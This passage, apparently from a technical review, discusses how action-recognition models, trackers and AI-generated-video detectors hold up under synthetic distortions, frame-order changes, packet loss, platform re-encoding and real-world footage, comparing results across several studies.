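Schiappa and colleagues ran a larger test, applying 90 distortions (18 kinds at five severities each) to the full test sets of Kinetics, SSv2, UCF101 and HMDB51, which has 7,000 videos in 51 classes. The distorted versions are called Kinetics-400P, SSv2-P, UCF101-P and HMDB51-P. They tested four convolutional networks (R3D, I3D, SlowFast and X3D) and two transformers (TimeSformer and MViT). The table shows the models' retained accuracy on Kinetics-400P, averaged over each family.

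| Family | R3D | I3D | SlowFast | X3D | TimeSformer | MViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 61% | 61% | 53% | 62% | 84% | 91% |
| Blur | 70% | 72% | 73% | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| Compression | 88% | 87% | 89% | 86% | 92% | 93% |
| Camera rotation and shake | 85% | 85% | 81% | 84% | 93% | 92% |
| Frame order and timing | 97% | 96% | 93% | 94% | 96% | 95% |

The transformers' advantage is largest for noise and absent for frame order and timing. It is less consistent on SSv2-P, where X3D retained 67 per cent of its accuracy under noise and 78 per cent under compression, compared with 59 and 73 per cent for TimeSformer.

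Later researchers have used the benchmark to test methods meant to improve robustness. *RobustFormer* (Bastola, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) uses Kinetics-400P to evaluate a transformer that filters out fine detail, where much of the noise lies, before comparing parts of a clip.

### When frame order matters

The most surprising result of the 2023 study is in the bottom row of the table, which covers five changes: skipping frames, shuffling frames within short segments, shuffling the segments themselves, freezing frames at random, and playing the video backwards. All six models lost less than 10% of their accuracy on Kinetics, but the four tested on SSv2 often lost far more. Each cell below gives the share of accuracy retained, first on Kinetics and then on SSv2.

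| Change | I3D | SlowFast | X3D | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames skipped | 96% / 60% | 92% / 64% | 95% / 88% | 96% / 98% |
| Frames shuffled within segments | 96% / 56% | 89% / 58% | 91% / 88% | 95% / 98% |
| Segments shuffled | 97% / 77% | 96% / 48% | 96% / 40% | 97% / 74% |
| Frames frozen | 96% / 43% | 95% / 49% | 95% / 65% | 99% / 76% |
| Video reversed | 96% / 23% | 92% / 22% | 95% / 26% | 96% / 46% |

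Two of these rows may contain a copying error. On SSv2, X3D and TimeSformer have identical scores for skipped frames and for frames shuffled within segments, although shuffling whole segments hurt both models badly.

The contrast probably arises because a model can often recognise a Kinetics action without following it through time. One frame with a racket, a net and a player is usually enough for "playing tennis". Singh and Chhipa likewise observe that a single well-chosen frame is often sufficient on Kinetics, UCF101 and HMDB51. In SSv2, however, one frame of a hand on a cup does not show which way the cup is moving. Training on Kinetics does little to make a model learn the order of frames, so disturbing that order has little effect on its accuracy. A high score for temporal distortions may therefore mean only that the dataset does not require timing, or that the model does not use it.

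HMDB51 fits this account less well than the other two datasets. After pretraining on Kinetics, TimeSformer kept 95 per cent of its accuracy on HMDB51 under the five temporal changes, but SlowFast kept 71 per cent and MViT 70 per cent.

Schiappa and colleagues averaged over ten clips per video on Kinetics but not on SSv2, which could also explain part of the gap. It cannot explain all of it, because Yi and colleagues scored single clips on both datasets and also found that changing the frame rate did more harm on SSv2.

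Schiappa and colleagues also tested rotation, either tilting every frame by the same angle or giving each frame its own random angle. On Kinetics, SlowFast retained 83 per cent of its accuracy with random angles and 70 per cent with a fixed tilt. On SSv2, it retained 10 per cent with random angles and 76 per cent with a fixed tilt. Random angles add false motion to the clip, which does the most harm to a model that relies on real motion.

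The reversal scores on SSv2 do not measure robustness, because by Price and Damen's count only 34 of the 174 classes keep their label when a video is reversed. If all classes were equally common, a model that named every reversed action correctly would retain about 20 per cent of its score against the old labels. The three convolutional networks came close to that, with 22 to 26 per cent. TimeSformer retained 46 per cent, possibly because it is less sensitive to direction. Its clean accuracy on SSv2 was also lower, at about 56 per cent compared with 61 to 63 for the others, judging by the published absolute and relative scores.

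### Disagreement about model size

Yi and colleagues concluded that robustness increases with a model's capacity and the amount of computation it uses. Their larger ResNet classified 59.2 per cent of the distorted clips in Mini Kinetics-C correctly, and the smaller one 53.3 per cent. SlowFast and X3D-M, which cut computation, retained less of their accuracy than ResNet-50. Schiappa and colleagues did not find this pattern. On Kinetics-400P, X3D, with 3.8 million parameters, retained 80 per cent of its accuracy, as did R3D, with 32.5 million. MViT, with 37 million, retained 91 per cent, slightly more than TimeSformer, with 122 million.

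Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of score. The larger ResNet was more accurate on distorted clips mainly because it was more accurate on clean ones. It retained 81.1 per cent of its accuracy on Mini Kinetics-C, compared with 80.5 for the smaller network, and the two did not differ on Mini SSV2-C. The claim that efficient models are less robust is just as uncertain. X3D-M needs about a tenth of ResNet-50's computation, yet it retained slightly more of its accuracy on Mini SSV2-C.

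X3D's poor result on Mini Kinetics-C still needs explaining. Schiappa and colleagues attribute the conflicting findings to their use of full datasets and two additional datasets. The studies disagree even about shot noise, which both tested, so the choice of distortions probably isn't the whole explanation. In the 2021 study, X3D-M retained 53 per cent of its accuracy under shot noise and ResNet-50 retained 68 per cent. In the 2023 study, X3D retained 79 per cent and R3D, also based on a ResNet, retained 78 per cent.

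A difference in training fits the numbers better. Yi and colleagues trained the convolutional networks themselves on half of the Kinetics classes, with nearly the same settings for each, and X3D-M scored ten points lower than ResNet-50 on clean clips. Schiappa and colleagues used publicly released Kinetics weights, and their scores imply a clean accuracy of about 76 per cent for X3D and 73 per cent for R3D. X3D may therefore have looked fragile in 2021 because the shared settings did not suit it, not because it was small. A controlled test would involve training several sizes of one design on the same data, using the best settings for each.

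Pretraining also affects how transformers compare with convolutional networks. Schiappa and colleagues trained five models on UCF101, both from scratch and after pretraining on Kinetics. With pretraining, the retained accuracy of MViT, the transformer, rose from 73 to 86 per cent, averaged equally over the five families of distortion. The change for the four convolutional networks ranged from a loss of five points to a gain of one. Without pretraining, MViT retained no more than X3D, so its advantage on this dataset came from pretraining and not from the transformer design alone.

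### Disagreement about training on distorted clips

Adding noise to training images often makes still-image models more robust. When Yi and colleagues tried this with video, moderate random noise lowered the smaller ResNet's clean accuracy on Mini Kinetics from 66.2 to 63.6 per cent and its accuracy on distorted videos from 53.3 to 50.1 per cent. Accuracy rose from 47.7 to 61.9 per cent under shot noise and also improved under rain, but it fell under the other ten distortions, dropping from 43.0 to 28.2 per cent under low contrast. Yi and colleagues suspect that fresh noise in every frame adds false temporal information.

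They then trained the same network on one distortion at a time, using 40 classes. Nine of the twelve resulting models had lower average accuracy across the distortions than a model trained on clean clips. Retained accuracy, which is accuracy on distorted clips as a percentage of accuracy on clean ones, can mislead. The fog-trained model retained 100.5 per cent, but it was right on only 41.6 per cent of clean clips and 41.8 per cent of distorted ones. The model trained on clean clips retained only 83.4 per cent, although it was more accurate on both, at 78.9 per cent on clean clips and 65.8 per cent on distorted ones.

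Schiappa and colleagues got a more favourable result. They further trained a ResNet-50 and an MViT, both pretrained on Kinetics, on UCF101 with distorted clips. The ResNet became more robust after training on Gaussian noise, speckle noise and rotation, but less robust after training on a mixture of visual and temporal distortions. The MViT benefited less than the ResNet.

The choice of test distortions probably explains much of the conflict. The visual distortions in the 2023 test were shot noise, impulse noise, a fixed tilt and a shifting crop, most of which resemble the distortions used in training. The 2021 test included fog and contrast, where noise training hurt performance most. If Yi and colleagues had tested only on shot noise and rain, they would have reported a clear success. Dataset size matters less, since noise training also failed on the full Mini Kinetics and Mini SSV2 sets.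 Pretraining and the different networks may also contribute, but neither study varied them separately. Both sets of results fit the pattern for still images, where training on a distortion helps mainly with similar ones.

### UCF101-DS

Schiappa and colleagues collected UCF101-DS to check the synthetic results against real footage. They searched YouTube for the names of 47 UCF101 actions combined with terms such as "at night", "underwater" or "animation", then checked the videos by hand and cut them into clips of less than ten seconds. The set has 4,708 clips from 536 videos.

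The two main models ranked in the same order on real videos as on synthetic ones. When both were trained on clean clips, MViT was generally more accurate than ResNet-50. MViT did better with obstructed views and unusual scenery, while ResNet-50 did better with changed playback speed and with very young or old actors. The result for age is based on only 47 clips.

Training on distorted clips had less consistent effects. ResNet-50 became more accurate on UCF101-DS after all four kinds of distortion training, which suggests that the benefit can extend beyond the distortions used in training. MViT became much less accurate, and after training on visual distortions it was roughly half as accurate as the version trained on clean clips. Such a large loss may mean that this training run went badly, and it is weak evidence about transformers in general.

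UCF101-DS cannot confirm the synthetic scores for each family of distortion. It contains 616 clips with unusual lighting, 287 with bad weather or mud and 59 with obstructed views, but no category for sensor noise or compression. Many of the other clips change the content of the scene, for instance by replacing the person with an animal or a toy. The dataset has no paired clean clips, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with the distortion. Many clips also share a source video, so a few videos can decide the result for a small category. For example, one high-jump video supplied 31 clips, of which MViT got 14 right, ResNet-50 got 9 and X3D got 2.

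### Models from 2026

More recent models often start with an encoder, a network that learns from unlabelled video to turn a clip into a list of numbers. In *Latent Video Prediction Learns Better World Models*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) compared four encoders of about 300 million parameters each. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each.

The encoders learned different tasks. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1, from Meta, learned to predict an abstract description of hidden parts of a video. VideoMAEv2 learned to reconstruct the hidden pixels. VideoPrism, from Google, learned to match videos with text and to predict hidden parts.

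For the temporal test, Alrasheed and colleagues used 1,738 SSv2 clips under ten conditions:

- three ways of rearranging the frames;
- one frame (the first, middle or last) repeated throughout;
- three kinds of pure noise in place of the video;
- the video played backwards.

On clean clips, accuracy was 63.6 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1, 61.6 per cent for V-JEPA 2, 43.5 per cent for VideoMAEv2 and 20.6 per cent for VideoPrism. All four kept moderate accuracy when the order of whole segments changed, but interleaving frames from different parts of the clip lowered it much more. With pure noise, all four fell to chance, as they should, because the clips no longer show any action.

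Most of these conditions are therefore controls and do not belong in a robustness average. The single-frame condition is especially useful because a model that keeps its accuracy on one repeated frame is not relying on motion, so its score on shuffled frames doesn't measure how it handles timing. VideoPrism failed in a different way. Its accuracy was close to chance, but it would have ranked first on stability alone because its internal description of a clip barely changed when one frame replaced the whole video.

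The same team repeated part of the study on EGTEA Gaze+, a set of first-person kitchen videos with 106 action classes. The table shows clean accuracy, followed by retained accuracy averaged over three severities.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Five visual distortions | Moving grey block | Frozen frames | Missing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79% | 97% | 97% | 89% | 86% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 75% | 94% | 94% | 88% | 71% |
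| VideoMAEv2 | 54% | 90% | 92% | 82% | 54% |
| VideoPrism | 34% | 70% | 81% | 84% | 30% |

The five visual distortions are motion blur, snow, pixelation, impulse noise and brightness. A sixth, elastic warping, greatly reduced the accuracy of every encoder and is not in that column. The "frozen frames" test replaces between one-eighth and five-eighths of the clip with a single repeated frame. VideoPrism retained slightly more of its accuracy than VideoMAEv2 in this test, though its accuracy was much lower.

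Reversing the kitchen videos caused the same labelling problem as in SSv2-P. When the V-JEPA 2 models changed their answer, they switched to an opposite action about four times in five, for example from opening to closing. VideoPrism did so for 43 per cent of its changed answers.

These results weaken the early conclusion that transformers are more robust. All four encoders are transformers of about the same size, but the share of accuracy they retained under the five visual distortions ranged from 70 to 97 per cent. In another test on SSv2, Alrasheed and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with two transformers trained fully on that dataset, TimeSformer and VideoMAE, the predecessor of VideoMAEv2. TimeSformer, the most robust model of 2021, lost accuracy fastest as the visual distortions became more severe.

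It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the prediction task, because the encoders also differ in training data, resolution and clip length. Alrasheed and colleagues checked the effect of the amount of data by adding the original V-JEPA, which was trained on about 2 million clips, compared with 22 million for V-JEPA 2. Both models had a clean accuracy of 70 per cent on the full SSv2 test set and were about equally sensitive to reversal. When patches were missing from the kitchen videos, however, V-JEPA retained 57 per cent of its accuracy and V-JEPA 2 retained 71 per cent. More data, or the longer training that came with it, may therefore help with missing parts of the picture without changing how the model represents the direction of time.

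Singh and Chhipa's test of MATA shows that the early warning about temporal scores still holds. The dives in their videos differ in brief movements and timing, and each model saw only one labelled example of each dive. Singh and Chhipa dropped one, three or five of the eight frames in the test clip and repeated the last remaining frame to fill the gaps.

MATA's accuracy fell by 5.9 points when frames were missing, while that of Task-Adapter++, the least accurate method in the test, fell by only 1.7. Task-Adapter++ therefore had the highest retained accuracy, 96 per cent compared with 93 for MATA, and it still ranks first after a correction for guessing. But on HMDB51, where appearance is often enough to identify the action, Task-Adapter++ was more accurate than MATA, with 86.5 per cent against 74.1. Task-Adapter++ probably lost little accuracy because it made little use of timing even when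 no frames were missing.

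## Testing after transmission and re-encoding

Singh and Chhipa simulated missing frames by removing them from clips after decoding, whereas a network loses parts of the compressed file. When social platforms re-encode a whole video, it stays watchable but loses fine detail.

### How one lost packet spreads

H.264, the compression format behind much online video, stores a few keyframes in full and the rest as differences from earlier frames. Leaving motion aside, the decoder rebuilds the frame t places after a keyframe K as

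frame t = K + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₜ

where each d is a stored difference. An error in K therefore appears in every frame until the next keyframe. An error in d₅ leaves the first four of those frames intact and spoils the rest. The differences also include instructions to shift blocks of the picture, so a damaged patch moves along with whatever it covers.

The next keyframe may be a long way off. By default, the common H.264 encoder x264 allows up to 250 frames between keyframes, which is ten seconds at 25 frames per second, or a whole Kinetics clip. Keyframes also run the greatest risk, because they are large and the network splits them across many packets. If a keyframe fills 40 packets and the network loses a share p of all packets, the chance of losing at least one of the 40 is

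1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰

This comes to 4 per cent at a loss rate of 0.1 per cent, 33 per cent at a loss rate of 1 per cent, and over 98 per cent at a loss rate of 10 per cent.

Chang and Fu (2022), in *Lost in Transmission*, found apparent damage of this kind in Kinetics-400 itself. Some of the 400 randomly chosen videos they checked had blocky patches that followed the motion from frame to frame. A test on supposedly clean Kinetics clips therefore already includes a little transmission damage.

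### Four simulated links

To measure the effect on models, Chang and Fu streamed videos from a computer to itself through software that imitates a network link. They took the settings from Pantheon, a benchmark calibrated to measurements of real links. They used UDP, a protocol that sends each packet once without checking whether it arrived. Live camera feeds often work this way, whereas a service that resends lost packets would deliver the complete video late.

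The experiments covered seven datasets and four tasks: action recognition, tracking, segmentation and captioning (describing a video in a sentence). The table gives results for one action recogniser, TSN, and one tracker, PrDIMP. The tracking score is roughly the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes, as a percentage.

| Link | Packets lost | Bandwidth (megabits per second) | TSN on Kinetics-400 | TSN on SSv2 | PrDIMP, tracking |
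|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal to India, Wi-Fi | 4.77% | 0.57 | 23.4% | 9.7% | 25.6 |
| Mexico to California, mobile | 0% | 2.64 | 66.6% | 21.0% | 40.5 |
| Brazil to Colombia, mobile | 0% | 3.04 | 68.6% | 18.1% | 48.5 |
| Within India, wired | 0% | 100.42 | 69.4% | 33.4% | 62.0 |
| No network fault | – | – | 69.4% | 34.4% | 61.6 |

On the link from Nepal, TSN's accuracy on Kinetics-400 fell from 69.4 to 23.4 per cent. IR-CSN, the most accurate of six models on that dataset, fell from 78.4 to 33.6 per cent. For tracking, the last row shows the score on videos streamed over a fault-free link, because streaming alone had already lowered it from 70.5. These models are old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but H.264 still spreads errors in the same way.

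High packet loss smeared colours and left blocky patches, while low bandwidth cut frames off the end of the video. On the Nepal link, the median SSv2 clip shrank from 4.17 seconds to 0.08 seconds, a single frame. Chang and Fu also applied each kind of damage separately to samples of 2,000 Kinetics videos and 1,000 SSv2 videos. The next table shows TSN's accuracy.

| Dataset | Clean | 10% of packets lost | Only the first 0.2 seconds sent |
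|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 67.2% | 24.5% | 55.0% |
| UCF101 | 80.3% | 50.7% | 74.3% |
| HMDB51 | 59.3% | 35.4% | 46.3% |
| SSv2 | 35.5% | 20.0% | 11.8% |

Packet loss did the most harm on Kinetics, and truncation did the most on SSv2. This agrees with the frame-order tests, in which timing mattered more on SSv2.

Training on damaged clips barely helped. At a loss rate of 20 per cent, it raised a small ResNet's accuracy on HMDB51 by 3.0 points. In the published table, the ResNet trained on clips from one of the four links and tested on the same link was 0.5 to 3.4 points less accurate than a network trained on clean clips. Adversarial training made the model worse on every link. Shrinking the videos to 144 lines before sending them was more useful, because a smaller file needs less bandwidth. It raised accuracy on the Nepal link from 43.3 to 55.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on clean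 video by 3.3 points.

### Scores from shortened and missing videos

Truncation raised tracking scores. PrDIMP scored 61.6 on full-length streamed videos, but 91.3 when only the first 0.2 seconds arrived. It also scored 69.1 over a link of 0.12 megabits per second, compared with 60.9 over a link of 100 megabits per second. A tracker starts with the correct box in the first frame and tends to drift later, so cutting the end of a video removes the hardest frames.

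Suppose a tracker overlaps the true box by 90 per cent in the first second of a ten-second video and by 50 per cent after that. Its average overlap is 54 per cent. If only the first second arrives, the average rises to 90 per cent, although the user has lost nine seconds of tracking. To measure how damage to the received frames affects the tracker, the evaluator should compare its score on them with its score on the same frames of the clean video. To measure the performance of the whole system, the evaluator should count each missing frame as zero overlap, which gives an average of 9 per cent.

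Many files would not open after transmission. For their main results, Chang and Fu scored only the videos that stayed readable on all six links they simulated (the four above and two more wired ones). They could therefore compare the links on the same videos, but those were the videos that survived transmission best. On SSv2, 16,310 of 24,777 videos became unreadable on the Nepal link and 17,751 on the Mexico link, so the scores cover at most 7,026 videos. If TSN's 9.7 per cent accuracy held for every readable video on the Nepal link, the model would be right on about 3 per cent of the videos sent.

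Segmentation was the extreme case, because only one clip, "parkour", stayed readable on all six links. Every segmentation score in the main comparison therefore comes from that clip. The segmentation model STM scored 96.3 on the clean version and 14.0 on the Nepal link. It scored 97.1 on the Mexico and Brazil links, slightly better than on the clean version, because those links had cut the clip to less than 0.2 seconds. Chang and Fu acknowledge that this evaluation may be too lenient. One clip is enough to show that a link can ruin segmentation, but not to estimate how often that happens.

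Tracking and segmentation tests also need a correct answer for every frame, and streaming can drop or repeat frames. Chang and Fu therefore searched up to ten frames ahead in the original video for the best match to each received frame, and used that frame's box or mask. A badly smeared frame may match the wrong original, in which case some of the measured loss comes from misalignment. Matching frames by timestamp is safer where the software preserves timestamps.

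The captioning results show that counting changed answers can overstate the harm from network damage. On the Nepal link, 74.4 per cent of captions changed, but 48.6 per cent changed even without network damage. BLEU-4, a measure of shared phrases with human captions, fell only from 41.5 to 37.6. An evaluator who uses the flip rate on free text should first measure how often the text changes without network damage.

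### Estimating a platform's settings

Re-encoding can invisibly delete the evidence for a forgery, whereas a lost packet usually leaves visible damage. The evidence can disappear because encoders save space by rounding. The encoder describes each small block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size, and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 10, a pattern of strength 96 is decoded as 100, and one of strength 4 as 0. Viewers do not notice that the faint pattern is gone, but it may be the trace that a video generator left behind.

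How much a platform removes depends on its encoder settings. The emulator in *Bridging the Gap* estimates them from a few uploads. It expresses compression as a constant rate factor (CRF), an encoder setting on which higher numbers mean lower quality. The procedure has four steps:

1. Upload a small set of videos and download the platform's versions.
2. Read the resolution and frame rate of each downloaded version.
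3. Re-encode the original at that resolution with a CRF of 21, then 22, and so on up to 50. Stop at the first value for which the file uses no more data per second than the platform's version.
4. Average these values over all videos with the same output resolution, and use the average to process new videos.

For example, if the platform's version uses 1,100 kilobits per second, and the original uses 1,180 when encoded at CRF 27 and 1,050 at CRF 28, the estimated CRF is 28. The estimate varies with the content because a busy street takes more data than a plain wall. In repeated random draws from 54 uploads at one resolution, the estimates stabilized once a draw contained about 30 videos.

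To check the emulator, the team trained detectors of face manipulation on videos that had never been on a platform, then trained them further on either real platform copies or emulated ones. Both greatly improved the detection of fakes on Facebook and YouTube, by similar amounts except for one type of manipulation on YouTube, for which real copies helped more. Results were similar for videos uploaded in 2025, although they were less consistent for Facebook and YouTube than for BlueSky. Upload limits had left the team with at most 26 videos at any one resolution on Facebook and YouTube.

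This is good evidence that emulated videos work for training, but less direct evidence that they work for testing. Two encoders can use the same amount of data but discard different details, and averaging the setting across videos hides differences between them. A more direct check would be to run one detector on the real and emulated copies of the same videos and compare its scores.

### Reality Perception Gap

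Liu and colleagues use simulated platforms on a larger scale. Their benchmark, released in November 2026, has 10,000 videos, about 70 per cent of them forged. Recent generators such as Wan 2.2 and LTX-2 produced some of the forgeries, and others are real videos in which software has replaced a person or changed the lighting. Every video goes through a chain of re-encodes that imitate six platforms. In total, 40 per cent of the videos are re-encoded once, 30 per cent five times, 20 per cent ten times and 10 per cent twenty times.

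The team tested 18 detectors at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of real videos. WaveRep caught the most fakes, at 14.1 per cent. Skyra-RL, which builds on a model that handles both images and text, caught 11.4 per cent. The other sixteen caught 4 per cent or less, and random scores would catch 1 per cent.

D3 was the best at ranking fakes above real videos, with an AUC of 0.69, but it caught only 1.3 per cent of fakes at the strict threshold. AUC measures ranking across all thresholds, whereas the strict threshold depends on the few real videos with the highest scores, and almost all the fakes scored below those. People also found the videos hard to judge. In a survey of 225 students and AI specialists, who each saw 22 clips, 55 per cent of the answers were right, which is no better than calling every clip fake.

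### Separating content from compression

A detector may do badly on this benchmark because compression destroyed the evidence, it does not recognise videos from the new generators, or it never worked well. To distinguish these causes, Liu and colleagues tested four detectors in three stages. They first used AIGVDBench, a dataset from *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026), then their own videos before platform compression, and finally the same videos after 5 to 30 re-encodes. The table gives the approximate AUC for three of the detectors.

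| Detector | AIGVDBench | New videos before platform compression | Same videos after 5 or more re-encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Skyra-RL | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| D3 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Only the re-encoding changes between the last two columns, so it must have caused WaveRep's sharp drop. Skyra-RL loses more in the previous step, but the generators, the subjects and the sources of real footage all change there, so it is unclear which of these changes mattered. D3 is equally mediocre in every column, so neither new content nor compression explains its low score.

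Ma and colleagues provide separate evidence that the generator matters. They converted every video in their dataset, which covers 31 generators, to H.264 so that a detector could not tell real from fake by the file format. An X3D network trained on videos from one generator, Open-Sora, had an AUC of 1.00 on new Open-Sora videos but only 0.62 on videos that another generator, LTX, had made from existing footage. Because of the conversion, WaveRep's 0.98 on this dataset was measured on videos that had already been through one H.264 encode.

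Liu and colleagues included no level between zero and five platform re-encodes in their sweep, so it gives no AUC for a single re-encode, the most common case in their benchmark.

### How common long chains are

Sharing a video within a platform usually reuses the file the platform already holds, so a video can reach millions of people after one re-encode. Long chains of re-encodes build up only when people repeatedly download a video and upload it somewhere else. Liu and colleagues give no figures for how often this happens. They stop at twenty re-encodes because AUC hardly changes after five. This is a sensible reason to leave out longer chains, but it does not show that chains of five are typical.

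The mix of re-encoding chains strongly affects the overall detection rate. Suppose that WaveRep catches only 1 per cent of fakes after five or more re-encodes, which is chance level at the strict threshold. To reach 14.1 per cent overall, it must catch about 34 per cent of the fakes that were re-encoded once, since 0.4 × 34 + 0.6 × 1 is about 14. On a platform where 95 per cent of videos had been re-encoded just once, the same detector would catch about 32 per cent. This rough estimate is more than double the published figure, though the detector would still miss two fakes in three. A platform could measure its own mix by matching uploads to earlier copies of the same video.

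### Detectors that withstand one re-encode

Another paper from November 2026, *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection*, reports much more favourable results. Jiang, Li and colleagues use a network that compresses and rebuilds each video, and a classifier that examines the errors in the rebuilt version over several consecutive frames. They train the two together so that the errors on real and generated videos become easier to tell apart.

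On the FakeParts test set, the average AUC was 0.97 both before and after a single H.264 re-encode, even at CRF 28, the strongest compression tested. On HRFVideo, which has highly realistic fakes from newer generators, the AUC stayed above 0.92 at the same setting.

Liu and colleagues use CRF values from 22 to 24 in their four H.264 platform profiles, so a single pass at CRF 28 compresses more heavily if the resolution is the same. Gentler compression in each pass therefore does not explain the difference from their results. But most of their videos go through at least five passes, with changes of format and resolution along the way, and the generators also differ.

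The choice of metric widens the gap further. Jiang and colleagues report AUC and average precision, not the share of fakes caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the detector's scores for real and fake videos followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 would mean catching about 63 per cent of fakes at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and an AUC of 0.92 about 37 per cent. Actual scores rarely follow such curves, as D3's result shows. But 37 per cent is close to the rough estimate of 34 per cent for WaveRep after one re-encode, so the two papers' results may differ less than their headline figures do.

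### Frame rate

A detector that withstands compression can still fail when the frame rate changes. Umar, Sahar and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Advection Deficit*, estimate how everything in the picture moves from one frame to the next and use this to predict the next frame. Their measure is the part of the change that the prediction misses:

deficit = unexplained change / total change

The method is based on the idea that generated videos contain more change that motion cannot explain, such as drifting textures. The full detector adds three other measures of motion and change. On 385 clips, its AUC fell only from 0.85 to 0.84 after the strongest H.264 re-encoding tested. Lower frame rates had a far larger effect in a pilot test on 32 real and 32 generated clips.

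| Frames per second | Average motion between frames | AUC of the deficit alone | AUC of the full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.8 pixels | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 19.3 pixels | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 28.6 pixels | 0.50 | 0.60 |

At 10 frames per second, the deficit alone performs no better than chance. With so few clips, the margin of error is about ±0.10 for the first figure in that column and ±0.14 for the second, so the drop is too large to be random variation, though its exact size is uncertain. The drop probably occurs because objects move further between frames, which makes their motion harder to estimate, so real videos also show a lot of unexplained change. In a separate test on 50 real clips, skipping every other frame raised the average deficit from 0.43 to 0.62.

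Jiang and colleagues retrained their detector at 2, 4 and 8 frames per second and tested each version at its own rate. The AUC changed by less than one point, which shows that the method works at several rates. This experiment did not test whether a trained detector works at a rate it was not trained on. Their standard version takes only two frames per second, so reducing a video from 30 to 10 frames per second would leave it with nearly the same frames.

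For Umar and colleagues, the detection software may be a greater danger than the platforms. Liu and colleagues measured six platform profiles, which allow 30 or 60 frames per second, but a program that reads every third frame of a 30-frame-per-second video to save computing time gives the detector only 10 frames per second. The evaluator should therefore record both the file's frame rate and the rate that reaches the detector.

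### Comparing the tests

The table sets out the choices behind the three verdicts.

| | Liu and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Umar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encodes per video | 1, 5, 10 or 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Frame rate | 24 per second, with 40% of videos sped up or slowed down | Detector retrained at 2, 4 and 8 per second | Same motion measure at 30, 15 and 10 per second |
| Main score | Fakes caught at 1% false alarms | AUC | AUC |
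| Result | At most 14% caught | AUC above 0.92 | Little loss from compression, chance level at 10 frames per second |

A detector can have a stable AUC and still be of little practical use. When Umar and colleagues set a threshold to catch 90 per cent of fakes on the same 385 clips, the full detector wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the real videos. At these rates, if 1 per cent of a platform's uploads were fake, only about one in thirty flagged videos would be fake.

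A fair comparison would test all three kinds of detector on the same videos after zero, one, two, three and five re-encodes, at the original frame rate and at lower ones. Each detector would use the same threshold throughout, set using real videos after the usual processing. The results for one to three re-encodes would be the most informative, because WaveRep loses its signal somewhere between zero and five re-encodes.

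## Testing with distortions recorded in real scenes

Software can imitate a platform's compression closely because an encoder is a program. Smoke, blood and dim light are physical, so a simulation of them includes only the effects its programmer thought of. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *SegSTRONG-C* that a real camera raises its sensitivity in dim light, which adds noise that software leaves out if it only lowers the pixel values. Recording a real distortion captures such side effects without anyone having to list them.

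The effect of a real distortion is hard to isolate because other things in the scene usually change with it. The rainy clips in a driving dataset usually show different streets and traffic from the sunny ones. During an operation, smoke appears when the surgeon burns tissue, so the instruments are also in different positions. If a model does worse on smoky clips, the smoke may not be the reason, a problem statisticians call confounding.

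### Frames a fraction of a second apart

In 2019, two teams published early tests of still-image classifiers on real footage. Both avoided most of the confounding by comparing frames from almost the same moment of the same video.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, took frames from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of short videos with labelled objects. They trained each of twelve network designs in two ways, giving 24 networks. They scored each network by taking the videos in which it was right about a chosen frame and measuring how often it was also right about a neighbouring one. More accurate networks scored higher. Across the 24 networks, the score had a correlation of 0.96 with robustness to changed colour saturation, but −0.1 with robustness to pixelation. They therefore proposed colour changes as a substitute test when no video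 is available.

Taori and colleagues later objected that this score partly tracks ordinary accuracy. If a network's errors on neighbouring frames were independent, the score would equal its accuracy. Real errors tend to occur together, but a more accurate network is still more likely to get the second frame right. It is also more likely to be right on recoloured pictures, so the two scores can rise together without either kind of robustness causing the other. In their own data, after correcting for accuracy, they found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5 between robustness to colour changes and robustness on video. One network trained on images with altered saturation lost 1 point under that distortion, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but on video it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

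Shankar and colleagues used the stricter worst-frame score, pm-k. Neighbouring frames can differ greatly when the camera swings or an object moves fast, so four trained reviewers checked 71,660 pairs of frames and rejected about 19 per cent as wrongly labelled or too different. The remaining frames form 3,139 groups of similar frames across two datasets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. The reviewers also added missing labels to 41 per cent of the central frames they kept from YouTube-BoundingBoxes. Gu and colleagues had used the same source without such a review.

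The published median drops in accuracy are 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The median across the paper's full list of models is about 15 points on YTBB-Robust, so the published 10 may cover only some of those models. The table compares four kinds of training.

| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: central frame | Worst frame | YTBB-Robust: central frame | Worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
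| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained with JPEG compression | 68.8% | 53.2% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 trained against L-infinity attacks | 54.3% | 40.8% | 53.6% | 43.2% |
| ResNet-50 tuned on frames from similar videos | 80.8% | 65.7% | 91.4% | 82.0% |

Shankar and colleagues trained several networks on noise, blur or compression to find out whether compression artifacts in the videos explained the drop. This training did not help. The network they chose to represent the group in the table lost slightly more points than the ordinary network on both datasets. Adversarial training reduced the drop by 1.5 points on the first dataset and 2.8 on the second, but the resulting network was less accurate than the ordinary one on both central and worst frames.

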